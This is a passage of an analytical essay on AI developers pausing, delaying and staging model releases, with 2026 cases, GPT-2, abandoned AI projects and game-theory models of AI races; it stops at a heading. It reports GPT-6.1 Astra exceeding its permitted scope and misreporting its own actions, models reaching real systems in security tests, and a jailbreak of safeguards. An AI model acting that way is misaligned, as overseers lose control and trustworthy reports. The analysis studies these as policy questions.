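In three incidents, Anthropic's own models had also reached real computer systems during security tests. 北京商报 reports that the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and pausing non-essential training.

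The article quotes no statement from Anthropic supporting this, so the claim is less well supported than OpenAI's published account of its own pauses. Even if the claim is accurate, it describes something narrower. Freezing a training environment's configuration prevents changes to its settings, but training can continue inside it. "Non-essential" could also exclude the company's most advanced models, which matter most here.

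Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman supported him. Their support for a general slowdown is not evidence that either has stopped any work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it announced that it would hold the model back, which AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described as a delay and other outlets as a cancellation. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas:

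- **Staying within authorised scope.** It was more likely to do things that its task did not permit.
- **Reporting its own actions.** It gave less accurate accounts of what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". AP reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

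Persistence can cause this problem even if a model is no less careful at each step. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of exceeding its permissions each time it meets an obstacle. If it gives up after 10 obstacles, it will exceed them in about 10% of difficult tasks. If it keeps going through 50, that rises to about 39%. Persistence also makes the model more useful, so a company can't simply train it away.

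Exceeding permissions and failing to report it also make each other worse. If a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of tasks and fails to report 50% of these cases, 1% of tasks involve a violation the user never hears about. If both rates rise by half, to 3% and 75%, that figure more than doubles to 2.25%.

#### Outside reactions

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause.

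Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and thought slowing down was the wrong goal. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

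Baronchelli's comparison is right in principle, but a carmaker can usually measure brake failures against an agreed standard. OpenAI's explanation compared the new model with the old one. This check is useful because it stops a company from giving up safety a little at a time, but it depends on the old model being safe enough. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout.

### Projects that companies gave up

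Companies have abandoned AI projects more completely than this, although something usually survived.

In 2014 Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was marking women down for technical jobs. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", for example in the name of a chess club. Engineers corrected for particular words but could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, and later set up a new one to try automated screening again, with more attention to diversity.

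In June 2020, during US protests over racism and policing, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that was due to include face matching. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its promise, a position that depends largely on whether the system counts as "general-purpose".

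**Face recognition at Microsoft.** Days after IBM's announcement, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police until the country had a national law on it. The company said it was not selling the technology to US police at the time. In 2022 it began retiring existing features that guessed people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. One reason was that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are or how to infer them from a face.

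Google had a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage as part of Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. In June 2018 managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. The Defense Department continued the project with other companies.

**Photo tagging at Facebook.** In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would stop recognising faces in users' photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of its daily users had turned the feature on. Earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy lawsuit over the feature. Facebook deleted the templates but kept the underlying software.

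### What usually causes abandonment

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns among 61 automated systems that government bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The systems' uses included flagging possible benefit fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk.

In about half of the cases, one reason was that the agency doubted whether the system worked. For example, the London borough of Hackney dropped a system for predicting which families needed help because the data were patchy and it had not delivered the expected benefits. Protest, critical journalism and legal action were the next most common reasons. Agencies' own concerns about bias or privacy appeared much less often. Many systems had several problems at once, so it is difficult to say which was decisive.

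Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which organisations stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. They found a common process with six phases:

1. **Discovery:** somebody notices a possible harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** people work out what the system is doing and why.
3. **Dissemination:** they spread the news to others.
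4. **Dialogue:** critics and the system's owner argue about what to do.
5. **Decision:** the owner chooses whether to abandon it.
6. **Death:** the organisation takes the system out of use.

Campaigns can move back and forth between these phases. For example, an owner may respond to criticism with a small fix, and critics then have to show that the harm continues.

Project Maven fits this pattern well, with employees as the critics. GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well because OpenAI's own researchers discovered the problem and the company decided to stop before outsiders had used the model. That decision is closer to the 2019 definition, since nobody outside the company had to be harmed first. But the public heard about it afterwards, so outsiders could not help diagnose the problem or debate what to do.

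An important limitation of both studies is that they cover only systems that organisations paused or abandoned. If protesters had targeted 20 of the 40 algorithms in such a sample, that wouldn't show whether protest works half the time or one time in a hundred, because the sample leaves out the protests that failed. It also leaves out projects that companies dropped quietly. A developer that deletes an experiment after finding a dangerous flaw in it has little reason to tell anyone.

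### Do companies only abandon commercial failures?

A sceptic could argue that companies abandon only projects that are failing commercially, then take credit for being responsible. The older cases give this view a lot of support. Amazon's tool worked poorly. Press reports at the time suggested that face recognition brought IBM little revenue. A Google executive told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, when the company's annual revenue was more than $100 billion.

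Maven is a less convincing example than it looks, though. The work could have grown to $250 million a year, according to leaked internal emails, and it could have helped Google win other military contracts. Facebook also had a reason to keep photo tagging, which was popular, although keeping it carried a large legal risk.

The stops of 2026 are harder for the sceptic to explain because the projects were valuable, and stopping them delayed research and used up staff time and computing power. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model looked set to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The July pause affected models that OpenAI intended to sell. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests that the August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer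 slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

The sceptic can reply that continuing would have been expensive as well. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its permissions and then gives a misleading account of what it did. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers after a summer of incidents, and another could have driven away customers or led to stricter regulation. It is therefore hard to separate concern for safety from concern for the business, and OpenAI's managers may not have separated them either.

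This reply changes the sceptic's claim substantially. The sceptic first claimed that companies stop only when a product is failing, but GPT-6.1 had not failed commercially, because nobody had tried to sell it. The revised claim is that companies stop when a danger to others is also a danger to themselves. That is more plausible. If it is right, companies will be slower to stop when the harm falls on people who are not their customers, or when nobody can trace it back to them.

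OpenAI's losses were also limited. The July pause lasted two weeks and the September stop at most eleven days, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back GPT-6.1. These stops show that a leading developer will give up some time and money for safety, but they are weak evidence of whether it would give up a valuable kind of system altogether. The largest planned run could provide better evidence if OpenAI discloses what it decided to do with that run and why.

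## Delaying release and releasing in stages

A developer can delay a full release without making everyone wait. It can give the model to a few trusted users first, offer the public a weaker version, or keep the model on its own servers so that it can withdraw access later. Developers usually learn a lot about their models from outsiders, and what they learn is much more useful while they can still change their plans.

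### Degrees of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges six release options from fully closed to fully open. Five are levels of access, and the other, staged release, is a way of moving between them over time.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few outputs the developer has chosen | DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to take back |
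| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | ChatGPT | Yes |
| API | A connection that lets other people's software use the model | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research group | No |

A developer can also give access only to people it has approved. This works fairly well when the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for risky behaviour and cut people off, but badly when users download the model, because an approved user can pass the weights on. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

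The big step in a staged release is from offering a model through an API to letting people download its weights. Partnership on AI notes in its deployment guidance that developers who have openly released a model's weights cannot shut down the systems others build with them. It asks developers who widen access in phases to consult the guidance again at each phase.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, which it did. But switching a model off doesn't take back what people have already obtained from it, such as any software flaws it found for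 a hacker or any outputs a rival saved for training.

Delays also differ in what brings them to an end. Partnership on AI, in its work on publication norms, separates several kinds:

- In a delayed release, the developer waits until safeguards are in place.
- In a timed release, it announces a date in advance.
- In an evented release, it waits for something to happen, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.

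A timed release stops a developer from using safety as an excuse to keep its work secret forever, but the date may arrive before the safeguards are ready. A delayed release with no set date can wait for the safeguards, but the developer may keep postponing it in the name of safety.

### GPT-2

The first major test of these ideas was GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version instead. It did not adopt a plan to release larger versions in stages until May.

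| Release in 2019 | Parameters (roughly, the number of weights) | Share of full size | Credibility score from readers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its staged release, explains that the gaps between releases were for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

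#### What happened between the stages

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result describes GPT-2 with a human editor.

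The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism retrained GPT-2 models to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon looked for bias in GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether retraining a model made its writing harder to detect.

OpenAI also worked on detection, and by November it had a program that caught about 95% of the full model's text. Even at that rate, most of the articles it flagged could be human-written. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million articles and the program wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would catch 9,500 GPT-2 articles but also flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only 990 human-written articles.

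OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding also mostly concerned the smaller versions, since few people had the full model.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model even though its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and even though its detector was well below the standard it had set. One reason was that readers found the full model only slightly more credible than the August version. This comparison is relevant but a little too lenient, because small increases can add up over several releases. The increase in credibility over the May version was more than four times as large as the increase over the August version.

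In August, OpenAI had said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans. It did not say which findings would change them, so it is hard to know whether the last stage was ever in doubt.

#### Could other people build it anyway?

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back the largest versions of their own model, Grover.

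This is decent evidence that a norm can influence people whom nobody can compel, but the norm didn't influence everyone. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, recreated GPT-2 as an open-source model within months. A determined government could do the same, so withholding the original will not stop one, though it might still stop a spammer who won't put in that effort.

#### Was it publicity?

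Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the early reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative among academics who work on language. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

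A more substantial objection was that the delay harmed research. Cohen argued that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own text. OpenAI's results partly supported him, since detectors became more accurate when they trained on the output of larger models. OpenAI had tried to reduce this harm in May by publishing a large collection of GPT-2's output, but outsiders still couldn't generate or test their own samples.

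Others thought staged release was a useful experiment even if it was unnecessary for GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for staging to help much, but that staging might set a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted people in the field to have examples to learn from before they had to handle anything more dangerous.

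Huyen's view seems about right. The company probably enjoyed the attention, but that doesn't show that its concern was fake. GPT-2 was a good model to practise on because releasing it too early or holding it back too long would do little damage. For the same reason, its release could not show whether staged release works for a really dangerous model.

### Three releases in 2026

| Model | Trigger | Length of the delay | Who got access first |
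|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Nine weeks until the public got a model of the same class | About 50 organisations, for security work only |
| GPT-5.6 | A US government request over cybersecurity | No end date in the first reports | Trusted partners approved one at a time by the government |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | 27 days from the announcement to release | Customers in OpenAI's security programme, then paying users |

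#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its alignment. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

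Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking ability. A company that did only what its written policy required could have launched the model.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. These results suggest that the restriction was more than publicity.

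More surprisingly, finding flaws had become easier than repairing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some of the rest were unpatched only because the usual deadline is 90 days and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

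On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, covering industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that the company had "yet to develop". One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

Like the later 5.1 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it presumably had most of them working by 2 June. It may have been waiting for the last results, but outsiders had no way to tell what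 had changed in that week.

The government's order of 12 June came three days after the launch. As far as Anthropic could tell, it was a response to a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

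Unlike GPT-2, Mythos has never been available to everyone in the same form. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the latest version. This looks more like a permanent licensing system than a delay. It makes sense for an ability that is as useful to defenders as to attackers, provided Anthropic can tell them apart.

The restriction probably achieved more than the one on GPT-2 because Anthropic had somebody to warn. Partnership on AI points out that someone who finds a software flaw can privately tell whoever maintains the software, but nobody can patch people's tendency to believe a fake video. The same applies to fake news articles. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, thought the restriction sounded necessary because it would give the software industry time to prepare.

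#### GPT-5.6

In late June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with two government offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

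The case raises the question of who should choose the early users, since a developer may prefer customers who will praise the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose early users, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

A government office is more independent of the developer than the developer's own sales team. But it is not neutral in the way the proposal intended, because it could favour its own contractors or exclude its critics. Approving customers individually is also slow, so it might be manageable for 50 companies but not for the millions of people who use a popular model.

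We learn less about the model from this arrangement than we did about Mythos from Glasswing. Stan's report describes the request and the approval process but gives no results from the preview. A preview reduces exposure while it lasts, but it makes the eventual release safer only if somebody uses the time to find and fix problems.

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Critical ability roughly means being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios reported that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

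By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical definition, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. The extra tests had made the model look more dangerous, but the work on safeguards had made OpenAI more confident that it could contain the danger. A company that delays a release has to be prepared for tests to reveal more danger, and it can't assume that work on safeguards will make it more confident of containing that danger.

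The delay lasted 27 days, counting from the announcement. OpenAI had not published a release date, so it is unclear how much later Astra came out than it otherwise would have. On 28 August, before the release, the company restarted the large training run it had been holding back, after putting its new security requirements in place.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme got the model first, followed by paying subscribers and businesses. Their version could do defensive work such as reviewing code, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it blocked users from creating exploits. A small group of testers got access to the model's more advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to give other approved defenders access later.

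OpenAI learned enough to add monitoring to every public use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant computing power. The monitoring can stop an agent mid-task, and OpenAI warned that it would sometimes stop harmless work, including work by people defending their own systems.

A short delay can be worthwhile for one model, but it is not enough to keep humans in charge across the industry. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that this would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause".

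### When is a delay worth it?

A developer should keep delaying a release as long as the expected harm it avoids is greater than the benefit people lose by waiting. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and people lose 1.5 units of benefit for each week they wait for the model. If four weeks of work on safeguards would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%, the delay would avoid 10 units of expected harm and lose 6 units of benefit, so the developer should wait.

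The four-week delay reduces the expected harm from 20 units to 10 and loses 4 × 1.5 = 6 units, so it is worthwhile. Another four weeks would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.8%. That would prevent only 2 more units of expected harm and lose another 6, so the developer should release the model after the first four weeks.

Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and that this would cause half of the avoided harm anyway. The first four weeks then save only 5 units and still cost 6, so the developer should not wait. In general, if *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of disaster before and after the work, *H* is the harm, *r* is the share of the avoided harm that the rival would cause anyway, *b* is the weekly benefit and *t* is the number of weeks, waiting pays when

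(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *b* × *t*.

With the numbers above, the answer changes when *r* reaches 40%.

Staged release can change it back. If a few vetted organisations can get a third of the model's benefit during the delay without adding noticeable risk, each week of waiting loses 1 unit of benefit instead of 1.5.

| Decision | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
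| First four weeks | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Next four weeks | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| First four weeks, with a rival | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| First four weeks, with a rival and early access for vetted users | 5 | 4 | 1 |

How much a rival reduces the value of a delay also depends on how the developer uses the time. Better safeguards on the developer's own model don't stop attackers from using the rival's. But patches protect against attackers using any model, so a rival takes away little of the value of a delay like Glasswing, which was used to repair flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If it was right, most of the value of the delay came from repairs that would still protect people once those companies had such models.

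Nobody can measure the difference between a 1% and a 0.8% chance of disaster, so the rule is more useful for working out how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. In the example without a rival, a four-week delay loses 6 units, so the work done in that time has to reduce the chance of disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points. The developer can then ask whether its plans for those four weeks could plausibly do that, which they can't if it plans only to wait.

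The rule also assumes that the developer counts everyone's harms and benefits equally. A company that thinks mainly about its own revenue will give too much weight to each week of delay and too little to a disaster that harms other people.

### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI has long favoured what it calls iterative deployment. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* describes how the company applies this to hacking by checking who its customers are, releasing carefully, watching what people do, and improving its safeguards in response. The argument is that no laboratory can imitate millions of users, so a developer will never reach certainty by waiting and will still be surprised after release. Small, frequent releases should also make each surprise smaller.

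There is often a good argument for releasing in stages. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in a million. If a developer releases it to 100 million users at once, it should expect about 100 victims. If it stops at 1 million users first, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case and might prevent most of the others. But a trial with 10,000 users would show no cases 99% of the time, so a very small first stage can give false reassurance.

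The argument is much weaker for irreversible catastrophes, which a developer has to prevent rather than learn from. It also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model, so it gives little support for releasing weights early.

Early stages can also reveal too little about misuse, because the first users are often not the people likely to misuse the model. Glasswing's partners taught Anthropic a lot about finding and patching flaws, but they had agreed to use Mythos only for defence, so they couldn't show what criminals would do with it. In GPT-2's early stages, the public could misuse only a weaker model, and spammers who find a small model useless may still want a better one.

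Early release can also prepare the public. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as viruses and bombs, and deceptive ones, such as fake photographs. Knowing that bombs exist doesn't protect people from them, but Photoshop did limited damage, he argued, because everyone knows that photographs can be fake. He wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2 in full, or at least commit to a release date.

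In reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. One could add that scepticism has drawbacks too, since people who have learned to doubt every article will also doubt the true ones. Still, Zhang's distinction is useful. It makes a reasonable case for releasing GPT-2 but a poor one for releasing Mythos without safeguards, because knowing about AI hackers doesn't make a hospital any safer until somebody patches its software.

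Early release is also harder to justify when it mainly helps the developer. Partnership on AI notes that releasing first can bring market power, while secrecy can protect a company's intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, increasingly limited access to language models after GPT-2. Both caution and commercial self-interest could explain this. A company can make caution a more believable explanation by saying in advance what it will study at each stage and which results would make it stop.

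## Why competition works against the norm

A rival that is about to release a similar model can make an otherwise worthwhile delay pointless. The rival can reason the same way, so both companies may release early even though each would rather both had waited. Askell and colleagues built their 2019 paper around this problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Responsible development takes time and money that a company could have spent on building its system faster.
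2. Coming first is worth more than coming second, and second more than third.
3. A company that cuts its safety work therefore improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's.
4. The others cut their own safety work to catch up.
5. The companies end up in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with more dangerous systems.

Responsible AI development is a collective action problem. All the companies would gain if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. This can happen even if none of them is reckless. A company could think its own system is worse than no system at all and still release it because it expects a rival's to be worse.

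Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies bear less of that cost, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a model is and partly because many of the people harmed by a failure would not be customers.

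Competition can create a collective action problem for companies while benefiting their customers, as a price war does. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

### The two-company game

Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop responsibly (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). The table shows what one of them gets, with made-up numbers.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
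|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | *a* = 10 | *b* = 0 |
| Company defects | *c* = 8 | *d* = 4 |

Let *p* be the company's trust in its rival, meaning the probability it gives to the rival cooperating. Cooperation is rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

With these numbers, acting responsibly is the better choice only if 10*p* exceeds 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to act responsibly will therefore cut corners, although it would much prefer that neither did. If the rival has the same doubts, both cut corners and get 4 each instead of 10.

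The trust a company needs depends heavily on the payoffs:

| Change to the game | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | Above 2/3 |
| Cutting corners alone pays less (*c* falls from 8 to 5) | Above 4/9 |
| Being responsible alone costs less (*b* rises from 0 to 3) | Above 1/3 |
| Cutting corners alone pays more (*c* rises from 8 to 12) | No amount is enough |

In the last case, the company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the two companies to trust each other would not help, because each would cut corners even if it were certain that the other would not.

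Even then, companies can have reason to cooperate if the game is repeated. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A company that defects gets 12 once and 4 in every later round, while one that keeps cooperating gets 10 each time. Cooperating is at least as good if the chance of a further round is always 25% or more. Askell and colleagues think a real race would unfold over many rounds, so they are more hopeful about cooperation than the one-round game alone would warrant. But if one company made a sudden leap in capability, there might be no later round to punish it in.

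### Five factors that help

The company's gain from cooperating is

*p* × (*a* − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × (*b* − *d*).

This increases with *a* and *b* and decreases with *c* and *d*. It also increases with *p*, provided that cooperation is more attractive when the rival cooperates too. These are the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify. (A note in their paper swaps *b* and *c*, but their formula gives the order below.)

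| Factor | What changes | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies let outsiders see how they make release decisions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | People use more AI because all of it is safer |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Customers stay with a company that delays alone |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A company that cuts corners pays a fine |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Companies realise that an accident would hurt all of them |

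In this formula, the best place to start depends on the level of trust. If trust is 0.2, raising *b* by one unit adds 0.8 to the gain from cooperating, while lowering *c* by one unit adds 0.2. If trust is 0.9, the same changes add 0.1 and 0.9. So between companies that distrust each other, protecting whoever holds back alone is more useful than punishing whoever takes advantage.

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A rival that believed this would have less to fear from OpenAI's success in the meantime, and less reason to hurry. However, OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

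### A race between many teams

In the two-company game, a company is either responsible or it isn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be, and allow any number of teams. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins the race.
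- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Nobody else's AI matters.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

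*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting *µ* = 2 into their formulas, so that dropping every precaution is worth half the full range of capability, gives these chances of disaster:

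| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in this model. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its safety just far enough to stop the second team from overtaking. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a tie means no precautions. Teams that don't know the race is close can't cut safety in response.

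The percentages aren't reliable forecasts, since the model assumes a single finish line and one choice per team. Some of the effects can also reverse. For example, when enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than capability, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open so that they can trust each other. This is compatible in principle with the race model, where the dangerous information is about capability, because companies can build trust by sharing information about their conduct. A company can explain how it tests its models without revealing how far ahead it is. In practice the two kinds of information can be hard to separate. When METR reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the evidence that outsiders needed to judge the risk was also evidence of Anthropic's position in the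 race.

### How well the premises hold

#### Does being first pay?

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first to market may not be an advantage. A company that comes second can copy the first one's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clearer. Some of the business research they cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

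The history of chatbots gives the doubters some support. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic had released a public chatbot. Yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as currently winning the AI race, with two consecutive quarters of profit.

But a company acts on what it expects, and a lead could become more valuable as AI does more of the work of building AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about 8% behind an equal rival. After six months, the rival's agents could handle tasks 2.8 times as long. This helps to explain why OpenAI could take short pauses in 2026 without an agreement, and why a company would be much less willing to take a long one alone.

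Competitive pressure also depends on the size of a company's lead. It is greatest when a rival is close behind, while a company that is far ahead has time to be careful.

#### Will customers pay for safety?

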